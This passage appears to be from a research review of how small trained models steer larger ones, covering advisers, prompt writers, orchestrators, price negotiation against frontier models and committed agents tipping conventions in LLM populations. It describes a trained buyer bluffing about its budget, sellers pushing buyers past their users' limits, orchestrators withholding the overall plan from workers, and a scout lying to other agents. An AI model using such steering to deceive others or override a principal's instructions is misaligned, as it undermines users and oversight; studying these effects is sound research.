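Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to advise a financial research agent sold by Samaya AI, the company where Koyluoglu works. The company ran the agent on 1,819 training questions using four strategies and graded the answers. A teacher model that could see the grades then wrote the advice that would have helped, and the adviser learned to write the same advice from the question alone. The final system did not use GRPO or any other reinforcement learning. The agent could treat the advice as a suggestion.

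On 220 public test questions, the agent met 56.6% of the grading criteria with the adviser and 52.9% without it. The agent's own high-effort mode met 56.0% and cost $1.81 per question, compared with $1.14 for the advised version. Koyluoglu also removed parts of the teacher's advice one at a time. Removing the general instructions, such as covering every company the question names, eliminated the whole gain. The agent could evidently do these things already, but it didn't do them reliably unless told to.

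### Writing one prompt in advance

These advisers all have to run alongside the larger model. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) instead trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write a single prompt that the larger model reuses for every question of a given type. The small model first reads the larger model's attempts at ten questions, with each attempt marked right or wrong. Its reward is the larger model's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt.

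The larger model in training was gpt-oss-20b. It has about twice as many parameters as the prompt writer but is older, so it may not be more capable. With the trained writer's prompts, gpt-oss-20b reached 51.6% accuracy on a set of puzzles, compared with 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts by Claude Opus 5. On hard reasoning questions, the scores were 27.5% with the trained writer's prompts, 23.0% with Sol's and 22.2% with Opus 5's. On block-stacking plans, Opus 5's prompts were clearly better, at 58.1% against 46.6% for the trained writer's.

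Prompts from the same writer raised the puzzle score of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from the same family as the training model, by 12.3 points on average. The benefit mostly disappeared outside that family. On average, GPT-5 nano gained 1.2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.7, GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 lost 3.4. The writer was given fresh attempts by each of these models, so it could have adapted its prompts to them.

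One of its prompts for the reasoning questions forbids phrases such as "I guess" and "probably", demands every intermediate step, and tells the model not to lower its effort. Singhal and colleagues had set gpt-oss-20b to low reasoning effort and picked tests on which more effort helps. So some of the gain may come from getting the model to reason more, which a user could also do by changing a setting. That would fit the loss on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a large reasoning budget, but not the losses on GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma, which also ran at low effort.

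### Deciding who does what

An orchestrator has more control than an adviser, because it can also decide what each larger model sees.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the Conductor, to direct seven worker models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a worker, gives it an instruction in plain language and lists which earlier results the worker may read. The last worker's output is the final answer. For one programming problem, the Conductor had the first worker design an algorithm and the second read the design and implement it.

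The reward was 0 for a plan the software couldn't read, 0.5 for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer, and 1 for a right answer. Training used 960 problems and 200 rounds of GRPO on two graphics cards. The table compares the Conductor with the best single worker on four sets of questions. Every worker was free to reason at length.

| Questions | Best single worker | Conductor |
|---|---|---|
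| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 90.8% (GPT-5) | 93.3% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 84.8% (Gemini) | 87.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 82.9% (GPT-5) | 83.9% |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 37.5% (Gemini) | 37.9% |

These gains are small. The mathematics test has 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem per run, and the science gain is about five questions out of 198. The advantage was much larger when Nielsen and colleagues limited the workers to short answers and little or no reasoning, as in training. The Conductor then scored 66.7% on the mathematics problems, against 46.7% for the best single worker. Its planning seems to replace work that a frontier model does by itself when allowed to reason at length.

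The Conductor used about three steps per question, so it used more computation than a single worker answering once. The extra computation doesn't explain its whole advantage, because letting a single worker revise its answer up to five times helped much less. On the four kinds of question used in training, the best worker that could revise its answers averaged 64.5% under the tight limits, compared with 72.4% for the Conductor.

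The 7-billion-parameter model's advantage comes partly from choosing good workers and partly from the instructions it gives them. A 3-billion-parameter version learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions but scored lower on programming. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger version's better instructions. If they are right, the wording of a 7-billion-parameter model's instructions affects how well models like GPT-5 perform.

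In *Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model directs a larger model by writing a Python function that can call the larger model, run code and combine the results. The researchers run the function on practice questions, show the small model the function's accuracy and some of its mistakes, and ask for a better version. They do this for ten rounds.

A version that beat all earlier ones earned a reward of 1, one that beat only the previous version earned 0.5, and any other earned 0. Instead of using GRPO, the researchers recorded many attempts in advance and trained the model to imitate them, giving an attempt with reward $r$ a weight of $e^{r/0.4}$. An attempt with a reward of 1 therefore counted about 12 times as much as one with a reward of 0. Training took about one hour on a single graphics card, and calls to the larger model cost $10 to $20 for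 each set of questions.

The biggest gain was on arithmetic word problems with awkward numbers. The small model's function asks the larger model for five short programs, runs them and takes the most common result. GPT-4o mini solved 43.0% of 800 problems when given five worked examples and 76.6% with the function, compared with 60.6% when the small model was not trained with reinforcement learning. The function also raised GPT-4o from 55.0% to 77.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 53.8% to 78.2%. All three models finished within two points of each other, as one would expect when Python does the arithmetic.

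GPT-4o mini improved from 37.4% to 45.9% on 138 graduate science questions, a task the small model had not trained on. Nie and colleagues didn't test the strongest reasoning models of the time, and note that a wider gap between the two models may cause new problems.

In both systems, the larger models never decide whether to accept the small model's plan. A worker under the Conductor receives what looks like an ordinary request, and the software controls what else the worker can read. The small model therefore doesn't need to persuade the larger ones, and a worker that would have objected to the overall plan may never see it.

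### Why larger models follow advice

These experiments can partly separate the effect of an adviser's position from that of its training. Advice from untrained advisers appeared in the same place in the prompt as advice from trained ones, and it also changed the larger models' behavior, often for the worse. Advice influences the larger model because of its place in the prompt, and training determines whether that influence is useful.

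It isn't clear how much authority an adviser needs. In the review experiment, GPT-5 was told to follow the guidance, while Samaya's agent was free to ignore the advice it received and improved anyway. Nobody gave the same advice to the same frontier model both as an order and as an optional comment, which would settle the question. It seems important that the larger model gets the advice without having to ask. When Asawa and colleagues let frontier models decide when to consult the adviser, the models rarely did.

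A trained adviser is also less effective with models it wasn't trained with. Agrawal and colleagues' advisers still helped when moved between Gemini and Claude, but less than advisers trained for the model they were advising. Anyone who steers a commercial model this way may need to retrain the adviser when the company replaces that model.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments tested advice that conflicted with the larger model's task. The advice either helped with that task or filled in something the request left open, such as the length of a review. If a user had asked for a long review and the adviser had recommended ten words, GPT-5 would have had to choose between its training to rank users above other sources and the prompt's instruction to follow the adviser.

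## Negotiation between small trained models and frontier models

An adviser and the model it advises work toward the same result, but a buyer and a seller negotiating over price have opposing goals, because every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. A small agent that gets a better price from a larger model has steered it toward a result that the larger model's user would not have chosen.

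### Private limits and the surplus reward

Economists describe a sale in terms of two limits, the highest price the buyer will pay and the lowest price the seller will accept. Neither side can see the other's limit. When the buyer's limit is higher, the gap between the two is the *surplus*, the total gain available from trade. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) explains that any price inside the gap leaves both sides better off than no deal, and that the exact price determines how they split the surplus. If the buyer's limit is below the seller's, no price suits both and they should walk away.

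The buyer's share of the surplus is

$$\frac{\text{budget} - \text{price}}{\text{budget} - \text{cost}}$$

If the buyer's budget is \$50, the seller's cost is \$30 and they agree on a price of \$35, the buyer's share is 15/20 = 0.75 and the seller's is 0.25. At \$48 the buyer would still have a deal, but a share of only 0.1.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a buyer with this share as its reward. A negotiation that ended without a deal earned 0. An offer above the budget ended the negotiation and earned −1. The reward depends only on three numbers and a few rules, so no person or model had to judge how well the buyer argued.

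### A 30-billion-parameter buyer

The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. It trained with GRPO against a frozen copy of itself that played the seller, negotiating over 802 products from Amazon. Each update used 512 negotiations of up to six rounds, so 60 updates took about 30,000 negotiations.

Liu, Chen and colleagues describe four phases. Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its budget. Over the first 12 updates, its opening offers dropped sharply and its share of the surplus rose. Between updates 12 and 20, it opened so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. It then raised its opening offers slightly until about update 30, and more deals closed. From then until update 60, its opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90%.

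The researchers attribute the last phase to more sophisticated persuasion, but they didn't test the buyer's words separately from its offers. The buyer may just have learned when to raise its offer, and by how much, against a seller that never changed.

In one test, the product was a cologne with a list price of \$70. The buyer's budget was \$56 and the seller's cost was \$23.24. The untrained buyer opened at \$50, the seller asked for \$60, and the buyer then offered its whole budget, which earned it a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at \$10, and the same seller replied that it couldn't go below \$30. The buyer tried \$25, then offered \$30 and said "I can go no higher", although its budget allowed \$26 more. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was about 0.79.

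The table shows results on 128 products that the buyer had not trained on. GPT-5.4 was set to high reasoning effort in both roles.

| Buyer | Reward, 30B Qwen3 as seller | Deals closed | Reward, GPT-5.4 as seller | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B Qwen3 | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.408 | 75.0% |
| Untrained 30B Qwen3 | 0.013 | 73.4% | −0.274 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.182 | 91.4% |
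| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion parameters) | 0.342 | 91.2% | 0.106 | 90.6% |

With the Qwen3 seller, the trained buyer never faces a larger model, so its 0.766 against GPT-5.4's 0.402 only shows that it bargains better than GPT-5.4 with the same opponent. The results with GPT-5.4 as seller are directly relevant to steering. The trained buyer earned more than twice as much from GPT-5.4 as a copy of GPT-5.4 did, although it closed fewer deals. It improved on the untrained version partly because it never offered GPT-5.4 more than its budget, which the untrained version did in 32.4% of negotiations.

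The figures for the GPT-5.4 seller are inconsistent. Liu, Chen and colleagues also report the trained buyer's average share of the surplus on closed deals, which is 0.408, the same as its average reward. Under their definitions the two can't be equal, because a quarter of the negotiations failed and earned nothing, which should pull the average reward below the average share. The two figures are also equal, at 0.182, when GPT-5.4 is the buyer. The appendix repeats both pairs to four decimal places without an explanation.

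For most of the other buyers, the reward is close to the listed share minus the rate of offers above budget. GPT-5.4 without reasoning, for example, has a share of 0.161 and an over-budget rate of 0.016. The difference is 0.145, and its listed reward is 0.146. This suggests that the "share" column counts failed negotiations as zero. In that case the rewards are correct, and the shares per closed deal are about 0.408/0.75 = 0.54 for the trained buyer and 0.182/0.914 = 0.20 for GPT-5.4. If instead the shares are correct as defined and the rewards are wrong, the correct rewards are lower, at about 0.31 and 0.17. The trained buyer is well ahead in both cases.

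### Sellers of four sizes

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers to find out how much size matters. The contracts have 7 to 10 terms. On some terms, such as price, the two sides always want opposite things. On others, such as a car's interior, each side has its own preference, so both can gain if each gives up what it values less.

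In one negotiation over a used car, the buyer, GPT-5.6 Terra, offered \$40,000 with a premium interior. The seller, a 12-billion-parameter model, had been asking \$42,500 but said it would accept \$40,000 if the deal included an annual service plan and accessories. The buyer agreed to the service plan but not the accessories, and the seller accepted.

The sellers were trained with GRPO against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, then tested in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Both buyers are much more capable than any of the sellers, though neither was among the strongest models available commercially in late 2026. A seller's score ranges from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and is −0.3 if there is no deal. The score isn't a share of the surplus, so the scores below aren't comparable with the rewards above.

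| Seller | Untrained | Standard learning rate | Tripled learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 4, 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.515 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.504 | | |

The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. At the standard rate, the gain from training rose steadily with model size, from +0.001 for the smallest seller to +0.078 for the largest. The smallest seller learned to get better contracts but closed fewer, and the two effects cancelled.

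With the rate tripled, the 4.5-billion-parameter seller now gained the most (+0.089). The two largest gained about 0.08 each, hardly more than they had at the standard rate with nearly twice as many steps. Much of the small models' apparent inability to learn was therefore due to an unsuitable rate, although the smallest seller still gained only 0.037.

At the tripled rate, the 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.086 above Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.097 above GPT-5.6 Terra when those models played the seller. Training explains this lead, but the untrained version had already scored at least as high as either of them, so the frontier models may just be mediocre sellers. The 4.5-billion-parameter seller is a better example of what training can do, because it started well below both frontier models and ended level with them. It runs on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card.

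Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest seller at ten times the standard rate. Its overall score rose by 0.050, more than it had at the tripled rate. The score rose by 0.112 against GPT-5.6 Terra, a relative of the models it had trained with, but fell by 0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5. Testing only on OpenAI's models would therefore have made the training look more successful than it was. After this training, more than half of the seller's messages began with "I appreciate", and nine in ten contained stray code. In the negotiations that failed, it repeated one refusal to concede until time ran out.

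These numbers come from one training run per model. The two smaller sellers also have a different architecture from the two larger ones, and about half of the increase in gains at the standard rate occurs where the architecture changes.

### Training against size

Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that training matters far more than parameter count, while Tabacof and Joglekar find that larger models end up with higher scores under both learning rates. These findings conflict less than they appear to. The Qwen3 buyer is about as large as the largest Gemma seller, so its success doesn't show what a much smaller model could do. Its rivals were larger models that nobody had trained to bargain.

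Training improves a Gemma seller's score about as much as moving up one model size. A trained 12-billion-parameter seller scores higher than an untrained one of 31 billion (0.601 against 0.542). A trained seller of 4.5 billion roughly matches an untrained one of 12 billion (0.518 against 0.525), but a trained seller of 2.3 billion scores well below it (0.460). Among trained sellers, the larger model always scores higher. The Qwen3 buyer improved by much more than one model size, probably because it did so badly before training, when it opened near its budget and often made offers above it.

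The choice of reward also affects how well small models negotiate. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate recorded negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a frontier model then brought the number of deals back up, but the models lost part of their gain in surplus. The researchers attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

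None of these experiments pitted a small trained model against a frontier model that was also trained to bargain. The small models have kept their advantage because companies haven't yet tried to remove it, at least in the models these researchers tested.

### Small models without training

Without training, small models usually bargain badly. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' tests with the Qwen3 seller, an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 closed about half its deals and won 9% of the surplus on those. Size alone doesn't help much, since an untrained 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 won only 17%.

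In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded colored chips that each player valued differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini gained much less from trade than GPT-4o did. About 90% of the two small models' offers were one-for-one swaps, which rarely lose money but usually gain little. Every group contained only one kind of agent, so the small models never negotiated with a larger one. Both small models are newer than GPT-4o, and o4-mini is better at many reasoning tasks, so their smaller gains may reflect habits more than ability.

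In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. For the same item, an Opus seller got \$2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid \$2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of \$12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for \$65 when Opus represented the seller and \$38 when Haiku did.

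The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for those employees' higher asking prices. Telling a model to be tough appears to be much less effective than training it on thousands of practice negotiations.

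### Why the first offer matters

An *anchor* is an opening number that pulls the final one toward it. Psychologists have long documented the effect in people, and it is the most likely explanation for how a small trained agent gets a better price from a larger model. With the same cost both times, the cologne seller first asked for \$60 when the buyer opened at \$50, and \$30 when the buyer opened at \$10.

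*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when two copies of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 negotiated over a car. In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and had little to do with how much the buyer or the seller cared about price.

When the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities, it identified them correctly in its reasoning but didn't profit from them. Sellers who knew what the buyer wanted tended to concede it, and their own average result fell by 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the buyer's rose by 0.069. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. Requiring each agent to write down what it would give and what it would ask for didn't make the deals more efficient. If large models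 understand the other side but bargain by adjusting from the latest number offered, a small agent needs to propose a good number and concede slowly, but it doesn't need to reason better than they do.

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, the most successful model opened far from its limit and conceded in measured steps. It had both the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. The larger Gemma sellers learned something similar. Before training, the 12-billion-parameter seller named concrete terms in its first message in 2.4% of negotiations. After training at the tripled rate, it did so in 76.6%, and the 31-billion-parameter seller did so in 99.7%. Those openings would have scored about 0.75 for the seller if accepted, and the final contracts scored about 0.13 less.

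Anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained more from training than any other, yet it opened with concrete terms in only 20.7% of negotiations. The Qwen3 buyer's deadlock shows that an extreme opening fails if the right concessions don't follow. All of this evidence is also correlational, since nobody varied the opening experimentally. Tabacof and Joglekar point out that they also didn't test a scripted seller that names a fixed offer and waits.

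A scripted negotiator might do surprisingly well. In Qian and colleagues' chip game, the best players were simple programs that asked for as much as they estimated the other players would accept. They captured 73% to 80% of the possible gains, depending on the version of the game, compared with 54% to 69% for GPT-4o. The programs only played against copies of themselves, so it isn't clear how GPT-4o would have fared against them. If a script could get the same prices from GPT-5.4 as the trained buyer did, the buyer's skill with language would not be necessary to get those prices.

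Following an anchor can be reasonable, because a low first offer can be evidence of a low budget. But a buyer trained to open low does so whatever its budget is, so its offers are almost useless as evidence. A seller that met the same buyer repeatedly could learn this, but the models in these experiments start every negotiation with no memory of the last one.

### A better price and a changed aim

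Getting a better price counts as steering in the sense used here. The Qwen3 buyer was trained to push prices down, and GPT-5.4 accepted lower prices from it than from the untrained version or a copy of GPT-5.4. This could happen without any change in GPT-5.4's aim, because its instructions were to sell as high as it could and never below cost. If its cost is \$30, selling at \$35 and selling at \$48 both comply, and a buyer that gets the price down to \$35 has only changed how well GPT-5.4 does its job.

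If the seller's aim had changed, the seller might go below its cost, reveal its limit because the buyer asked nicely, or argue for the buyer's interests. Going below cost is the easiest of these to check because it violates an explicit instruction.

Frontier models mostly keep to their price limits. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, every model broke its own limit in less than 1% of the negotiations where a deal was possible. Where no deal was possible, buyers broke theirs in at most 0.4% of negotiations and sellers in at most 2.3%. The prompts told the models to check every price against their limit before acting, which probably helped, and none of the opponents had been trained to push them past it. Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment with the Qwen3 buyer can't show whether a trained opponent could do so, because their software intercepted any reply in which the seller went below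 cost.

The same study contains a less reassuring result about buyers. The researchers gave the untrained 30-billion-parameter seller a short personality description and counted how often various buyers offered more than their budget.

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Insulting seller | Stubborn seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.2% | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, no reasoning | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
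| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.6% | 36.9% | 52.0% |

The Llama bargains about as badly as the untrained Qwen3, so it may not be the stronger model in any useful sense. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 are clearly stronger than the seller they faced, and a few words in that seller's prompt made them break their users' instructions several times as often, though the rates were still low. Some of these offers may also be careless mistakes, since a seller that keeps refusing gives the buyer more chances to make one. Nobody has yet trained a small agent with a reward for pushing a larger model past its limit, which would be a much harder test than any of these.

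A small agent also has a kind of control over prices that it lacks over opinions, because a deal requires both sides to agree. If a buyer refuses to pay more than \$30, the seller must accept \$30 or get nothing, however weak the buyer's arguments are. The experiments made this pressure stronger than it often is in real negotiations. Liu, Chen and colleagues' sellers had no other customer, and Tabacof and Joglekar told both sides that any deal above their limit was better than none. An adviser or a debater can't withhold anything the larger model needs, so a small agent that wins at bargaining may have much less influence in those roles, even over the same model.

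## A few agents in a large population

A small agent that never changes its position can get a better price in a negotiation, and it can also shift a large population whose members adjust to what they hear. In most experiments on the subject, these committed agents return the same answer every time, which a short script could do without a language model. Their influence is therefore limited by how the other agents respond to repetition, not by their own capability.

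### Why repetition works

The simplest model of repetition is averaging. Suppose a receiver puts the chance that a software update is safe at $x_t$. At every exchange, it moves a share $w$ of the way toward a committed agent's estimate $c$:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-w)\,x_t + w\,c$$

Each exchange multiplies the gap between them by $1-w$, so after $t$ exchanges

$$x_t - c = (1-w)^t\,(x_0 - c)$$

With $w = 0.1$, about 12% of the gap between the receiver and the sender remains after 20 exchanges. A receiver that starts at 0.2 and keeps hearing 0.9 moves to 0.27 after the first exchange and reaches 0.81 by the twentieth. If it gives the sender half as much weight, the same shift takes 41 exchanges. A committed agent with a poor argument therefore needs more exchanges to bring the receiver to the same position.

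In the group version, the DeGroot model, each agent averages over everyone it hears. If one agent is committed and the rest listen to it, even indirectly, they all eventually reach its position. This can take a long time. In a group of 100 that weighs every view equally, the committed agent has a weight of 0.01, and 82% of the gap between it and the others remains after 20 rounds. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that averaging many independent estimates normally cancels out their errors, but if most of the weight falls on a few agents, adding more agents no longer makes the group more accurate.

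Receivers may also stay attached to their first view. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull back toward it at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,x_0 + \lambda\left[(1-w)\,x_t + w\,c\right]$$

The receiver now settles between the two positions, after covering this share of the distance to the committed agent:

$$\frac{\lambda w}{1-\lambda+\lambda w}$$

With $w = 0.1$ and a mild attachment ($\lambda = 0.9$), the receiver covers 47% of the distance, moving from 0.2 to about 0.53, after which further repetition has no effect. With a strong attachment ($\lambda = 0.5$), it covers only 9% of the distance and stops at 0.26.

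Some language models follow these formulas closely. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), groups of five identical agents with different starting views discussed a topic, and simple averaging described some of the groups almost perfectly. The fit was worst for Mistral Large. The agents' fitted weight on their own current view was about one third, or one fifth when the fit also accounted for attachment to their starting view. If the other four agents share the remaining two thirds equally, each has a weight of about 0.17, so the 0.1 in the example is not unreasonably high.

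The two formulas fit other groups less well. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) notes that neither lets an opinion leave the range of the starting views, and treats this as a basic failing. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found that models also have biases that don't depend on any agent's starting opinion. These biases matter a great deal when agents choose between options instead of adjusting a number.

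### How a convention forms

A *convention* is a choice that works because everyone makes it, such as a file format or the side of the road to drive on. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) used the *naming game* to study how conventions form. They ran populations of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two random agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

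With each of the four models tested, all the agents eventually used the same name. Three of the models reached this point within 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. With only two names to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent that matched its first partner kept the same name 99.4% of the time, and one that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. A slightly more common name therefore produces more matches and becomes even more common.

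Some names won far more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By the third interaction, agents with mixed histories favored M, and the population tended to settle on it. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this bias. Ashery and colleagues call the favored name the strong convention and the other the weak one.

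However, agents can also agree quickly without influencing each other, because they start with the same habit. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes five models whose agents matched in every one of their first 20 interactions, always by choosing the first name in the list. Ashery and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the list for every agent each time.

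### How many committed agents it takes

Once a population had settled on one of two names, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to tip the population ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2, which is a majority. Part of this range may come from the set-up, since the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weak convention without any committed agents.

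*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* includes a run in which six committed agents in a population of 24 converted everyone else in 162 interactions. They made up 25% of the population, which is also the tipping point found in experiments with people. A committed agent has the same kind of leverage as a stubborn buyer because it won't change its choice. Every time an ordinary agent met a committed one, the names they chose didn't match, which gave the ordinary agent a reason to switch.

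Ashery and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four other open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are also far behind the frontier of late 2026, so the newer study improves the analysis more than it updates the models. It measured the tipping point for every pair in a set of eight conventions, using a mathematical model of large populations that the researchers checked against simulations.

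Even within a single model, the share of committed agents needed to replace a convention depended on which convention was in place and which one the agents promoted. In populations of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. For another pair of conventions, the figures were 21% and 29%. In one case, a convention gave way to a rival with no committed agents, and no number of committed agents could bring it back. It therefore makes little sense to quote a single tipping point for a model.

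Committed agents who cannot overturn a convention directly can sometimes do so in two steps, by moving the population first to a third convention and then to the intended one. Flint and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of these routes reduced the total committed share required. The presence of a third option that nobody promoted lowered the tipping point more often. Committed agents could often leave before the change was complete, but in 3% to 13% of cases their early departure let a convention they had not promoted take over. A small group may therefore be able to disrupt a population's convention without being able to choose which one replaces it.

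### Who talks to whom

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Real systems have more structure, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that structure matters by simulating 10,000 agents that chose names with probabilities recorded earlier from four models. The table shows the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention when any agent can meet any other, excluding conventions that collapsed on their own.

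| Model | To replace the weak convention | To replace the strong convention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 16.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4 | 26.2% | 28.8% |

Phi-4, which at 14 billion parameters was the smallest of the four models, was harder to tip than GPT-4o in both directions. As in single exchanges, a model's size is a poor predictor of how easily others can influence it.

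Passaro and colleagues then placed the agents on a network where most had a few contacts and a small number, the *hubs*, had many. The median tipping point was 16% when the committed agents sat at random positions, 3% when they occupied the hubs, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. Hubs take part in far more interactions, so a committed agent there reaches more of the population. An orchestrator that writes to every other agent is a hub, so a small model in that role may have much more influence than it would elsewhere in the system.

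For most of the models, randomly placed committed agents also overturned conventions more easily on a network than in a fully mixed population. The main exception was Llama 3.1, whose strong conventions were harder to overturn on a network. Tests in which any agent can interact with any other can therefore make a population look safer than it is.

### Small and large models in one population

Every population so far consisted of copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the only experiment in this section that mixed small and large models. Eight agents ran on the largest model of a family, eight on a medium one and eight on the smallest (for example, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). None of the agents was committed. Each began with a memory of 20 entries, all containing its own model's meaningless five-letter label.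 At each step, a speaker picked a label and a listener added it to its memory.

In all seven families, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label. When 12 agents of a larger model interacted with 12 of a smaller one, the larger model's label won 67% of the time for both GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude and 83% for Qwen 3.5. There was no clear winner among three models of similar size from different families.

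The researchers explain this with a number they call *assertion strength*, which measures how far a model exaggerates the majority in its own memory. A model with a strength of zero says each label as often as it appears there. A model with a high strength says the most common label more often than that, so a few contrary entries hardly change what it says. If $x_k$ is the share of label $k$ in what the population says and $w_k$ is the strength of the model that brought it, the share changes at the rate

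$$\frac{dx_k}{d\tau} = x_k\left(w_k x_k - \sum_l w_l x_l^2\right)$$

where $\tau$ is time in units of one full turnover of memory. A label grows if its weighted share, $w_k x_k$, is above the population's average. The fitted strengths for Gemma 4 were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from largest model to smallest. When each label has a third of the population, the weighted shares are 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and the average is 1.02. The smallest model's label therefore shrinks from the start, while the largest model's grows fastest. The process is noisy, but the largest Gemma's label won 78% of the trials.

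A small model that adjusts to the others will usually end up following the larger ones, so it has to stop adjusting if it is to steer them. Minegishi and colleagues describe a committed agent, which never adjusts, as the extreme case of the asymmetry they measured, but they didn't add any to their mixed populations. Nobody has measured how many committed small agents it would take to tip a population of much larger models. If larger models exaggerate the majority in their memory, they should be harder for a minority to tip.

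Anthropic's test with four scripted scouts gives some evidence on how frontier models handle a single dishonest sender. The scout that lied needed no skill. As it lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% because it noticed contradictions between reports more reliably. The naming game has no false reports to detect, because no label is more correct than another.

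### A bad position that outlasts its cause

Conventions are harmless when the options are equally good, but a population can settle on a position that its members would normally reject. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs. In a population of 50 copies of one model, they picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and didn't see its own previous choice.

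Let $m$ be the share of agents that hold opinion A minus the share that hold B, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The chance that an agent chose A followed one formula for almost every model and pair:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

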